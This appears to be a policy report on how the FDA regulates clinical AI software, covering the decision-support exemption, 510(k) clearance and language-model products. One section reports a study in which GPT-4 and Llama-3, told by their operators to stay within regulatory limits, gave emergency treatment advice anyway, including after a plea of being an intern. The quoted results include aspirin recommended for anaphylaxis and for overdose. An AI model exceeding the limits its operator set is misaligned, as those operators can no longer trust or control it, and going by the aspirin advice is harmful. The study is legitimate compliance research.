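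The FDA bases this rule on automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on automated suggestions. The only source it cites is a 2004 conference paper from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. A letter published by the Senate HELP Committee (2024), which oversees health policy, asked the FDA what evidence on automation bias it had reviewed and whether it knew of any harm to patients, but the revised guidance still cites only the 2004 paper. Doctors plausibly check less when they are rushed, but the cited evidence is thin support for a rule that excludes so much software.

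The guidance also has a new example about radiology reports. A radiologist looks at a scan and writes down the findings. Software then drafts a summary for the patient's report, including a specific diagnosis based on clinical guidelines, and the radiologist revises and finalises it. The FDA does not intend to regulate this software, but it would be a device if it produced the findings from the scan itself. A language model may therefore do much of the writing and some of the reasoning without clearance, as long as a human has looked at the image first.

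Two smaller changes also favour developers. Patient information no longer has to be the kind that clinicians normally discuss with each other, as long as accepted sources support its relevance. The FDA now asks for explanations that avoid "information overload", and Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to help companies that want to protect proprietary technology.

### Large deregulation or modest clarification?

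FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) calls it part of a significant shift in the agency's approach. Gonzalez and Newberger also read it as deregulation, and they question whether the agency has to some extent put innovation ahead of patient safety, since risk scores and likely diagnoses can harm patients if not properly validated.

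Other lawyers consider the revision less significant. Covington says it keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental deregulatory shift. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental, although it considers the change on single recommendations a significant departure. Cooley also says software that gives a single recommendation can now count as exempt, which is not quite what the FDA wrote. Such software is still legally a device, and Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA could later withdraw its tolerance.

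The modest reading describes the law more accurately. The statute has not changed, and software that reads images, supports urgent decisions or advises patients is treated as before. But for a company selling a language model to doctors, the change is probably larger than Covington's summary suggests. These models readily name one likely diagnosis or one drug when a doctor asks a direct question, and under the 2022 guidance doing so could by itself make the product a device.

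The FDA announced the revision as a measure about AI, but the guidance mentions AI only in a list of methods that a product's maker might need to describe. Covington notes that the agency does not address chatbots for clinicians.

### Two chatbots told to stay within the exemption

A company might try to keep a chatbot exempt by telling it to behave like exempt software. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-Like Output*, tested whether this works on the May 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3. The details and figures here come from their 2024 preprint, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*.

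The researchers began every conversation by telling the model that it was a decision-support tool in a doctor's office and that the FDA had not authorised it. It therefore had to follow two rules based on the 2022 guidance: it could only support a health professional or offer recommendations, and its advice could not replace or direct the professional's judgment. They also told it that giving a specific diagnosis or treatment would break these rules, especially in an urgent decision about a severe illness.

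They then made three requests. They asked for advice about preventive care for an imaginary patient, then for advice about an emergency, and finally they pleaded: "I am just an intern and I don't know what to do". They repeated this in five specialties, each with its own emergency:

- cardiac arrest in cardiology
- sepsis in family medicine
- anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, in immunology
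- acute stroke in neurology
- opioid overdose in psychiatry.

Because a model's answers vary, they ran each scenario five times, which gave 25 responses per model to each request.

Both models followed the rules on preventive care, although Llama-3 started a forbidden answer four times before replacing it with a refusal. In the emergencies, GPT-4 gave device-like advice in all 25 responses and Llama-3 in 52% of them. After the intern's plea, GPT-4 did so in 80% of responses and Llama-3 in 36%. In an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Weissman said the models still gave device-like advice when the researchers supplied several examples of acceptable answers.

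Weissman and colleagues judged all of the advice to be clinically appropriate. That is hard to reconcile with their table, which lists aspirin as Llama-3's advice for both anaphylaxis and an opioid overdose. GPT-4 advised standard first aid in those two cases, epinephrine for anaphylaxis and naloxone for the overdose.

Both models are now very old, so the percentages are a poor guide to how well current models would follow the same instructions. The FDA's rules have changed less, and advice in these emergencies would still fall outside the exemption in 2026 because the decisions are time-critical.

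The experiment also doesn't show that GPT-4 was a device, since that depends on its maker's intentions. But it is a warning to companies that want to sell a version for clinicians. Following the instructions perfectly would keep such a product exempt but make it less useful, because it would refuse to recommend epinephrine to a doctor whose patient was in anaphylaxis.

Weissman and colleagues suggest that developers could find more reliable methods of restricting a model to its approved purpose, or that the FDA could create a new kind of authorisation for general decision support. They concede that nobody knows the best way to assess the safety and effectiveness of a product with such a broad purpose.

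### A tool that answers from the literature

OpenEvidence is a purpose-built tool that answers doctors' questions from the medical literature. In December 2026 the company began offering every US hospital a free connection between the tool and the hospital's patient records, according to *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026).

A typed question about a patient's symptoms involves no image or signal. OpenEvidence's answers draw on peer-reviewed studies, which the statute gives as an example of medical information. The company says in its app-store listing that users must verify that they are health professionals. Its homepage has a button for constructing a "workup", a plan of tests for a patient. The FDA's examples of exempt software include a tool that ranks diagnostic tests according to a patient's symptoms.

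The company also has a good case on independent review. It says every answer cites its sources. In July 2026 it added a feature that rates the quality of medical literature using GRADE, a framework for judging medical evidence, as Pennic (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*. This feature is close to the FDA's example of the cancer tool, which summarises the strength of each study.

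The FDA describes a tool for choosing depression treatments that counts as a device partly because doctors cannot get the full reports of the studies behind it. Citing an article behind a paywall could weaken a claim to the exemption for the same reason. A connection to patient records raises another problem, because the doctor needs to know which parts of the record the software used and whether anything was missing.

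OpenEvidence's terms of use (2025) describe the service as educational and informational, not diagnostic, and include a warning against using its content in an emergency. The warning helps the company's case for the exemption under the rule on urgent decisions, but the disclaimer about diagnosis helps less because the product helps doctors plan tests.

OpenEvidence probably needs no clearance to answer non-urgent questions using the literature. This is an inference from the guidance, and the FDA could disagree about particular functions. If the company added a function for reading ECG traces, that function would be a device, but the rest of the product could stay exempt.

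### A sepsis alert

A sepsis alert monitors a patient's record and notifies staff when the data suggest sepsis. The FDA lists this kind of software among its examples of devices. The Epic tool that Narayanan and Kapoor use as a cautionary example fits this description.

The sepsis alert can pass the first two criteria if it uses only ordinary information from the record, but hourly readings of pulse and blood oxygen would count as a pattern and disqualify it. It fails the criterion on recommendations because it points to one specific condition, and the criterion on independent review because sepsis is urgent. The FDA tolerates single recommendations only from software that meets all the other criteria, so the alert would still not be exempt.

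Suppose instead that a doctor types the same patient's temperature, blood pressure and white-cell count into a clinician edition of a chatbot and asks for possible causes. The chatbot could well list sepsis. The FDA's examples cover software that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. The maker can probably offer this function without clearance if it intends the function for non-urgent decisions. If it advertised the chatbot to emergency departments for spotting sepsis, the same rule would apply as for the alert.

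In practice, the FDA is stricter with software that interrupts a doctor than with software that waits for a question. It has good reason to be, since false alarms can overwhelm staff and a busy doctor may follow an alarm without thinking. But a sepsis alert is most valuable when the doctor has not thought of sepsis, and then nobody is likely to ask a chatbot about it.

### How much advice needs no approval

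The exemption and the FDA's enforcement discretion together cover much of the advice that a doctor might want during an ordinary appointment. A company can sell software that suggests diagnoses, proposes tests, ranks treatments, checks for drug interactions and estimates long-term risks without first seeking FDA approval. The software must not analyze medical images or signals or advise on emergencies, and it must show doctors the basis for its advice. The approval process cannot be slowing the spread of this kind of AI, though uncertainty about the criteria might still deter a cautious company.

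The exemption also means that the FDA does not check whether exempt software gives good advice before doctors start using it. But Congress lets the health secretary remove the exemption from a software function that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, after giving notice and allowing time for comments.

Software that gives the same advice to patients does not qualify, because the statute covers only recommendations to health professionals. The fourth criterion suggests that Congress would forgo the regulator's check on the software if a trained person could check each recommendation, and most patients can't judge whether a study supports a diagnosis. Some low-risk software for patients still goes unreviewed under separate FDA policies, even when it counts as a device. Early drafts of the FDA's guidance proposed similar leniency for some decision support aimed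 at patients, but Covington notes that the agency dropped the idea in 2022 and did not restore it in 2026.

The distinction works least well in emergencies. Weissman and colleagues point out that much of the advice in their experiment, such as giving naloxone to someone who has overdosed, was suitable for an untrained bystander. Software designed to give a bystander that advice would fail two of the exemption's conditions, because the user is not a professional and the decision is urgent. A general-purpose chatbot, which probably doesn't need the exemption, can give the same advice to anyone who asks.

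## How AI devices are cleared by comparison with older devices

Software that reads an ECG trace or warns of sepsis falls outside the decision-support exemption, so its maker usually needs the FDA's permission before selling it. Makers of AI devices nearly always get that permission through the 510(k) route. They have to show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, which is a device already legally on the market, but they don't have to prove from scratch that the new device helps patients.

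### The three routes

US law sorts devices into three classes by risk. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports that AI devices have mostly fallen into the middle one, Class II, for which 510(k) is the usual route. Suppose a company has trained a model to find broken ankles on X-rays. It would go through roughly these steps:

1. It chooses a predicate. Software that finds broken wrists on X-rays would be an obvious candidate.
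2. It argues that the intended use is the same. Both products help a clinician find fractures, so the company treats the choice of joint as a detail.
3. It compares the technology. Any differences must "not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness", in the FDA's wording, which IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) quotes. A different neural network would probably pass, since the FDA would still ask how many fractures the software misses and how often it sees one that isn't there. Software that sent patients home before a clinician had looked at the X-ray would raise new questions.
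4. It tests the software's performance and submits the results to the FDA along with the comparison.
5. If the FDA agrees that the two devices are substantially equivalent, it clears the new one. The company may then sell it for the stated use, and other companies may cite it as their predicate.

If a device has no suitable predicate and its risk is low or moderate, the maker can ask for De Novo classification, which creates a new category of device. The FDA can attach special controls to the category, which are requirements that every later device of that type must meet. Until 2012, a maker could request De Novo classification only after the FDA had rejected its 510(k) application, as Alshahrani (2026) explains in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. High-risk devices need premarket approval, for which the maker must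 show that the device itself is safe and effective, without relying on a predicate.

### What the 1,614 entries are

IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, reports 1,614 authorised AI devices in September 2026, based on the FDA's public list. Alshahrani copied the whole table from the agency's website in October and counted the same number of entries, with decisions from 1995 to June 2026. The table doesn't list each device's route, but the submission numbers start with K for 510(k), DEN for De Novo and P for premarket approval. By these prefixes, 1,553 entries (96.2%) went through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval.

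Each entry on the list is an authorisation, so a product that returns to the FDA with a new version gets a new entry. Alshahrani estimates that the list contains 1,195 distinct devices, of which 95.1% used 510(k). About a quarter of the entries are ultrasound machines, CT scanners and other imaging equipment. The AI in these typically cleans up the image or helps position the patient, and does not make a diagnosis.

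The list also leaves devices out. The FDA says on the list's web page, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the list is not comprehensive and that the agency finds entries mainly by searching public documents for AI-related terms. The agency also adds some devices long after authorising them. In May 2025, Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues counted 168 devices for 2024 (*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 2025), but the current list has 235 for that year.

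The growth is too large for these problems to explain. The FDA authorised 18 AI devices in 2016 and 335 in 2025. Radiology accounts for 76% of all entries. These figures don't measure how often clinicians use the devices.

### From a breast scan to a heart scan

Clearances form chains because each cleared device can serve as a predicate for a later one. Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Black Box*, used public summaries of clearances up to October 2023 to trace the ancestry of 98 AI tools that detect, diagnose or prioritise findings on medical images. One of their chains runs as follows.

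- QuantX received De Novo classification in 2017. It helps radiologists assess breast lesions. Youssef and colleagues describe it as a mammography tool, but Alshahrani's table, drawn from the FDA's device listings, gives the scan as MRI.
- Koios DS for Breast descends from QuantX. It also assesses breast lesions, but on ultrasound.
- EchoGo Pro cited Koios DS as its predicate. It looks for coronary artery disease on ultrasound.

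The first comparison was between devices that examine the same organ with different types of scan, while the second was between devices that use the same type of scan on different organs. There is some case for each comparison, but QuantX and EchoGo Pro share neither the organ nor the type of scan. The FDA had made the first step easy by defining QuantX's category broadly, to cover any lesion suspicious for cancer on several kinds of scan. The second step is harder to explain because coronary artery disease is not a cancer.

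OsteoDetect, which detects wrist fractures, was an equally odd predicate for Transpara, which looks for breast cancer on mammograms. A prostate cancer tool later descended from Transpara. BoneView, another fracture detector, was the predicate for software that detects a collapsed lung.

Youssef and colleagues found mismatches of this kind in ten of the 25 or so tools that help to diagnose what they find. They found none among the 67 triage tools, which push urgent scans to the front of the queue and all descend from a single stroke tool that the FDA authorised in 2018. Finding none seems generous, because fewer than half of the triage tools analyse brain scans. The amount of drift depends on whether one describes the function as "alerts the team to an urgent scan" or as "finds a blocked artery in the brain". The 510(k) test is loose in the same way, since a maker can often describe the intended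 use broadly enough to cover both devices. The FDA has since granted 85 more clearances in the stroke tool's category, to 27 groups of manufacturers.

In *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023), Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger examined the predicates of AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third of the devices had an immediate predicate without AI. For some haematology and radiology devices, the last predicate with an AI component dated from 2001. In radiology, the AI's task changed frequently along the chains of predicates, which the researchers considered a safety concern.

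The 2024 clearances were similar. Of the 141 different predicates Almarie and colleagues identified for them, 50 were not AI devices. The researchers counted a predicate as AI only if it was on the FDA's list of AI devices, which is incomplete, so the true number is probably somewhat lower than 50.

A predicate without AI can be a sensible choice. If radiologists already use a program to measure a tumour by hand and a new one measures it automatically, the FDA can check whether the measurements agree. It is much less clear how a fracture detector helps the FDA assess a mammography tool.

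### Recalls

If an unusual chain of predecessors made devices unsafe, one might expect to see it in recalls. Muehlematter and colleagues found only a few recalls that might have affected the AI components of the devices they studied. A later study, summarised in the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recall events. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

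*Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023) covers 35,176 devices of all kinds that the FDA cleared through 510(k) between 2003 and 2018. By the end of 2020, 11.4% had been recalled in one of the two most serious categories. The rate for AI devices is lower, at about 6%, but most of them are recent and have had less time to be recalled.

Devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled themselves. This is a big difference, though fewer than 1% of devices had such predicates. Citing more predicates was also associated with a higher risk, and citing newer ones with a slightly higher risk. The study is observational, and some types of device may be prone to recalls and tend to cite each other. It is still decent evidence that a predicate's problems are worth checking before relying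 on the comparison. But the study covers devices in general, so it can't show whether an AI tool whose chain of predicates goes back to a wrist-fracture detector is worse at finding breast cancer.

### How long clearance takes, and what it requires

Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, calculated review times for the 952 AI devices on the FDA's list in November 2024. Almarie and colleagues did the same for devices authorised in 2024 alone. The medians are:

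| Route | All years to November 2024 | 2024 only |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 134 days | 151 days |
| De Novo | 264 days | 372 days |
| Premarket approval | 349 days | no devices |

The figures for De Novo and premarket approval are based on few devices, only four for premarket approval. Clearance times under 510(k) vary widely, from 7 to 722 days. IntuitionLabs gives a median of 142 days for 2025, so the surge in applications doesn't seem to have slowed the FDA. The agency usually decides on equivalence within 90 days, but this includes only its own review days, so the total time from submission to clearance is longer.

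Five months is an underestimate of the delay that regulation causes, because it is counted from when the maker submits its application. By then, the maker has already collected scans, established the right answers and tested the software. Companies that gave up or never applied don't appear on the list.

Costs are harder to determine. A 510(k) application is generally cheaper than premarket approval because the maker can rely on a comparison with an older device. The expense evidently doesn't keep all newcomers out, since 87 groups of manufacturers received their first listed authorisation in 2025, and 58% of all the groups on the list have only one authorisation. These figures don't show how many others the expense deterred.

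The FDA rarely seems to require the sort of trial that a new drug needs. Only 27 of the 952 entries that Zapotoczny and colleagues examined listed a registered clinical trial. Another study, cited by Alshahrani, found clinical performance studies for 56% of 903 devices. In 2024, 29% of public summaries gave both sensitivity (the share of sick patients a device detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly identifies as healthy). Youssef and colleagues found that the makers of 56 of the 98 imaging tools in their study did not disclose how they determined the right answers for their test images.

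These numbers are bad for anyone deciding whether to buy a device, but they don't show that the FDA had equally little information. The agency says the public summaries leave out most of the information an application may contain, so a hospital can often learn less from them than the reviewer knew.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

The Congressional Research Service notes that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. This approach works better for a scalpel than for an AI model that its maker wants to retrain every few months. A significant change can require a new 510(k) application.

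In 2022 Congress authorised the predetermined change control plan, which lets a maker carry out planned changes to a device without another application. The maker describes the changes and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the original application.

Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, has such a plan. The plan specified which changes the maker could make and the protocol for retraining and testing. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under the plan. The new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets, and the maker had to check that the update did not perform worse than the old version for particular groups of patients.

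Few AI devices have such a plan. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found one for 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that they consider this a possible "missed opportunity" to improve devices. Other counts are higher. Almarie and colleagues found plans in 28 summaries from 2024, and IntuitionLabs cites a count of 30 for 2025. Together these exceed Dabek and colleagues' total for all three years, so the studies must be counting differently. Even by the highest estimate, which is for 2024, five out of six devices had no plan.

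Dabek and colleagues don't know what is holding makers back. One likely reason is that a plan covers only changes that the maker can foresee when it applies. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an article about a European proposal for similar plans, points out that makers of innovative AI devices often can't foresee them. A plan is much more useful to a company that wants to retrain the same model on more X-rays than to one that hopes to switch to a better type of model next year or add a task that nobody had thought of.

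### Delay, or sorting into narrow functions?

For a company with a conventional imaging product, 510(k) looks like a moderate delay. It probably has a larger effect on what companies choose to build. Aidoc, which makes triage software for radiology, has 35 entries on the FDA's list but only six product names, because most of the entries are successive clearances of the same software for different findings. DeepHealth's chest X-ray product, which the FDA cleared in September 2026, runs on a foundation model that may have broad uses. The product was cleared for the narrower task of detecting and locating suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026).

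The route also favours products that resemble existing ones. Only 1.5% of radiology entries used De Novo or premarket approval, compared with 11.2% in other specialties. Alshahrani plausibly suggests that radiology has plenty of predicates because it has had AI devices since 1998. In 2024 the median De Novo review took seven months longer than the median 510(k) review, so the first company to do something new tends to wait longer than competitors that can then cite its device. This could discourage companies from going first, though some still do, as the 40 De Novo grants show. Of these, 22 opened categories that led to 181 further clearances.

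Critics object that equivalence to an older device provides very little assurance about an AI device. If a new bone screw has the same shape and metal as an old one, surgeons can learn something about it from the old screw's record. But two programs that look for breast lesions may be formally equivalent and still fail on different patients, because their makers trained them on different images. Youssef and colleagues argue that without details of the training data, users can't judge whether a claim of equivalence is valid. Muehlematter and colleagues want the FDA to give more weight to the distinctive characteristics of AI when it decides what counts as equivalent.

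Defenders of this route argue that the FDA also looks at how the new device performs, not just at its similarity to an older one, and that improvements get through quickly. Makers do not have to prove the value of the whole category each time, and the devices they compare theirs with are fairly recent. The typical predicate in 2024 had been on the market for 2.2 years. Some people would go further and exempt some devices from 510(k) altogether. The FDA can do this for types of Class II device, and the Congressional Research Service reports that the agency had been considering it for several types of radiology AI.

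The critics seem right that equivalence by itself is weak evidence. A breast cancer detector's safety depends on how it performs on mammograms, which its descent from a wrist-fracture tool does not show. But the critics have not shown that cleared AI devices are unusually dangerous. Any assurance of safety comes mainly from the performance tests, most of which the public can't see. The speed of the route may also add risk, since devices with newer predicates had slightly more recalls.

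### A model with many tasks

A fracture detector takes one kind of input and produces one kind of output. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) summarises the FDA's view that generative AI devices may accept open-ended inputs, perform several subtasks and respond differently to similar prompts. These differences make nearly every step of a 510(k) application harder.

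If a company describes its chatbot's intended use as answering doctors' questions about their patients, it will struggle to find a predicate with the same use. It could try De Novo, but that is only for low- and moderate-risk devices, and a chatbot that answers any question will sometimes get high-risk ones. The FDA would also have to write special controls for a product whose tasks nobody can list.

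The company could instead pick one task. This can work even for a language model, and the FDA has cleared one such product, UpDoc. But the clearance covers only that task, and the company has to justify the next one separately. Aidoc could do this for a series of findings on scans. A chatbot can answer thousands of kinds of question, so its maker would have to leave most of them out or seek clearance repeatedly.

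In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA floated a different approach, an assessment of competency "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed", according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. A device would first undergo benchmark tests and then clinical confirmation that it works as intended. A medical board tests a doctor on a sample of diseases and infers that the doctor can handle the rest. If that inference held for a model, a company could get permission for a broad range of tasks at once.

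The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) opposes assessing broad competency. The Chamber, whose members include both device makers and foundation model developers, wants the FDA to test each device on specific tasks within its intended use and keep the existing rules on classification and substantial equivalence. It has a point, because a model can do very well on an exam and then fail at something that any doctor who passed would find easy. Testing by task avoids this, but makers of general models would still have too many tasks to test. The FDA has not committed itself either way. It says its paper does not address whether the ideas would need new legal powers, and Covington points out that it is unclear how the paper's proposed measure of risk relates to the three existing device classes.

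Updates cause another problem when a device maker builds on someone else's model. The device maker can plan its own changes, but the model's developer decides when to alter or withdraw the model. The FDA has asked for comments on how contracts and technical controls could help device makers detect and respond to such updates. A maker could insist on keeping the exact version it tested, but its customers would then have an approved product running on an old model while the general-purpose chatbot on their phones ran on the latest one.

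## What happened to language-model products that sought approval

UpDoc is a phone app that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. Its maker, also called UpDoc, describes it as the first FDA-cleared platform with patient-facing large language models, according to HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026). The FDA cleared the app on 23 December 2025. The company announced the clearance on 25 June 2026, as it began introducing the app at a few large health systems.

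The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database shows that the agency received the application on 29 September and decided 85 days later, compared with a median of 142 days for AI devices in 2025. The company did no clinical testing for the application. The waiting time is therefore poor evidence that approval slowed UpDoc. The narrow scope of the company's application is better evidence.

### A dose calculator that can hold a conversation

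The FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc as substantially equivalent to d-Nav, Hygieia's insulin calculator. The application for d-Nav dates from 2018, before today's language models, and its patients enter their blood glucose readings on a keypad. Both products calculate the next insulin dose for people with type 2 diabetes, so the FDA accepted that they have the same intended use. Legally, both are "predictive pulmonary-function value calculators", a category evidently written for lung-function devices.

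A doctor has to prescribe UpDoc and set up each patient's treatment plan in a web portal. The plan specifies the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood glucose range and the rule for adjusting the dose. Suppose the rule is to add two units when the average morning reading is too high. The patient tells the app this morning's reading and confirms taking 20 units last night. If the average is too high, the app tells the patient to take 22 units from now on. By default it can't change a dose by more than 20% at a time, and it can raise the dose only every three to ten days, depending on the insulin.

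Unlike d-Nav, the app also asks about symptoms. It records whether a symptom is present but does not interpret it. If the doctor's plan covers the symptom, the app follows the plan, which may mean changing the dose. If the plan doesn't mention the symptom, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

None of the FDA's public documents on UpDoc mentions a language model. They describe a "Conversation Service", which talks to the patient, and a separate "Clinical Service". In *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, infers a likely design from these documents and UpDoc's patents. It thinks the language model turns what the patient says into structured data, conventional code works out the dose, and the model then puts the answer into words. Press reports from 2024 said UpDoc used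 several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4. Innolitics was at first unsure whether UpDoc's June announcement referred to this clearance or a newer one, but HLTH links it to this one, and Innolitics has since done the same.

If Innolitics is right, the model can ask for readings, doses, meals and symptoms, and it can pass on instructions, but it can't choose a dose, change the doctor's rule or suggest a diagnosis. The main danger is then that it records something wrongly. If a patient says "fifteen, sorry, fifty" and the model records fifteen, the code will calculate correctly but from the wrong number.

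The company tested the software, its security and whether patients and clinicians could use it safely. The public documents don't report how often the conversational part gets a number wrong, the figure a doctor would most want before prescribing the app. An earlier randomised trial at Stanford, which ran from 2021 to 2022, tested a voice-based system for adjusting insulin. Innolitics considers that trial the origin of the product, but the FDA's summaries do not rely on it.

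UpDoc also has a predetermined change control plan that lets the company add languages, insulins and ways to enter data. Every change must "maintain deterministic insulin dosing logic", according to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, so the company can't use the plan to let a language model start choosing doses.

A patient who reports blurred vision to UpDoc may therefore get a locked screen. A general-purpose chatbot could discuss possible causes with the same patient and whether to change the insulin. Locking is probably right for an app that nobody has tested on blurred vision, but it means UpDoc has to stop where a more capable product would reason about the patient.

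It is harder to say how much of this caution comes from the FDA. Innolitics advises companies to keep fixed clinical logic behind the conversation unless they are willing to take the slower De Novo route, which is fairly direct evidence that the approval route affects product design. But too much insulin can kill, so a hospital might well have insisted on a fixed rule even without the FDA.

### Products with breakthrough status

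Two companies have been seeking approval for broader uses of generative AI. RecovryAI makes a chatbot for patients recovering at home after surgery. Cognita makes a model that drafts radiologists' reports from chest X-rays. Both have received the FDA's breakthrough designation, which is for devices that could treat or diagnose serious conditions more effectively. The designation gives a company priority review and more contact with reviewers, but it doesn't permit sales or lower the standard for authorisation.

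Cognita's model is a device because it analyzes the scan itself. The FDA does not intend to regulate software that drafts a summary from a radiologist's own written findings, although the radiologist may sign a very similar report in both cases.

DeepHealth's chest X-ray product uses a foundation model and was cleared, so using one doesn't by itself prevent clearance. But that product had a narrower task with many predicates, whereas a model that drafts the whole report has to be right about everything it mentions or leaves out.

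Some companies may be waiting for others to seek approval first. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that firms were waiting for clarity from the FDA, and quoted a lawyer who said nobody wanted to be the guinea pig. Statistics on review times don't capture this delay, because a waiting company has not submitted anything, and it is difficult to measure in other ways. The lawyer's view may also be unrepresentative, since lawyers who advise on FDA matters mostly hear from companies that are worried about the FDA.

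### A closure and a missing market

Woebot, a chatbot that guided people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, closed at the end of June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that it closed largely because of the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorisation. She also said that AI was moving faster than the regulator, which had not worked out how to handle language models.

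Woebot is probably the best example of approval helping to end a product, though this is the founder's own explanation and free chatbots had become strong competitors. It is an awkward example of a blocked language-model product, because human writers had scripted its replies and it had operated since 2017 without FDA authorisation. It lacked permission to market itself as a treatment, which a company might need to persuade insurers to pay. The need for approval seems to have kept Woebot from offering a better product and gaining a better source of income, while users could already talk to ChatGPT for free.

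Companies can also avoid a regulator by staying out of its territory. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it did not offer the product in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. OpenAI gave no reason in its launch announcement. One possible reason is the EU's device rules, under which a feature that explains test results might well need a conformity assessment. Data protection law is at least as plausible, because health records get special protection in all of these places and the product's main attraction is that people can upload theirs. The list of excluded countries doesn't show which explanation is right, since Britain and Switzerland have their own versions of both kinds of law.

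Whatever the reason, the exclusion applied only to the health product. Someone in Paris could still paste blood test results into the ordinary ChatGPT and ask what they meant, but without the connection to medical records or whatever extra care OpenAI had put into the health version.

### Mental health

In November 2025 the FDA's advisers on digital health met to discuss generative AI in mental health care. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance From the Digital Health Advisory Committee on AI* reports that the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices by then, none of them for a mental health condition.

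People were using generative AI for this purpose anyway. In a survey that McBain and colleagues published in JAMA Network Open the same month, about 13% of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had used it for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous, which corresponds to roughly 5 million people. Someone who feels sad does not necessarily have depression, and a teenager who asks a chatbot about an argument with a friend is not necessarily using it in place of a therapist. But some of these users surely do have a mental illness, and the chatbots they consult are not authorised to treat it.

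The list may be empty because companies lacked evidence that their products worked or chose to sell them as wellness products, so it is not proof that the FDA turned away good products. Mondaq notes that the FDA exercises enforcement discretion over some low-risk software, which gives companies a reason to keep their claims modest. Experts at the meeting called for a clearer line between wellness products and medical devices, and for a distinction between products that people buy directly and those that a clinician prescribes and oversees.

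### Two dimensions of risk

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, its first attempt at a broad approach to generative AI devices. Under this approach, the agency would sort the devices' functions by two dimensions of risk. It presented the paper as part of an effort to get innovative medical products to market faster (FDA, 2026).

The first dimension is what the function does. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists four levels: giving information without directing anyone to act, giving information that directs action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting autonomously. A cardiovascular risk score is at the first level, and urging someone to seek emergency care is at the second. The other dimension is how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Software that autonomously prescribes antibiotics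 for confirmed strep throat is less risky than software that autonomously starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't make it less directive. It would consider how a realistic conversation develops, because a chat that begins with general facts can end with instructions. A function for patients may count as riskier than the same function for doctors, because patients are less able to spot mistakes. The FDA would also count excessive caution as a harm, including sending everyone to the emergency department or refusing questions that the device ought to answer.

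Devices higher on the grid would need more testing. Exam-like benchmarks would come first, then clinical confirmation, which could be more or less strict. At the lenient end, a company could run the device on old patient records, or in a hospital without showing anyone its output. The strictest option would be a prospective study with patients. Where a question has no single right answer, the standard might be a panel of clinicians or "a median clinician in practice". The second standard matters because a regulator that compares a device with an ordinary doctor will accept some errors.

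The paper's examples of high-risk information include advice on adjusting a patient's long-acting insulin. UpDoc gives this kind of advice, and the FDA cleared it without clinical testing. The two positions are compatible because the paper is about generative functions, whereas in UpDoc a doctor's rule determines the dose. But they suggest how much evidence a company might need if it wanted the model itself to adjust the dose.

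### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after

The paper's most important idea, which the FDA is considering, is to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the maker monitors it more closely after it goes on sale. The maker might repeat the original benchmarks at intervals, have independent clinicians check a sample of real conversations, and watch for changes in performance.

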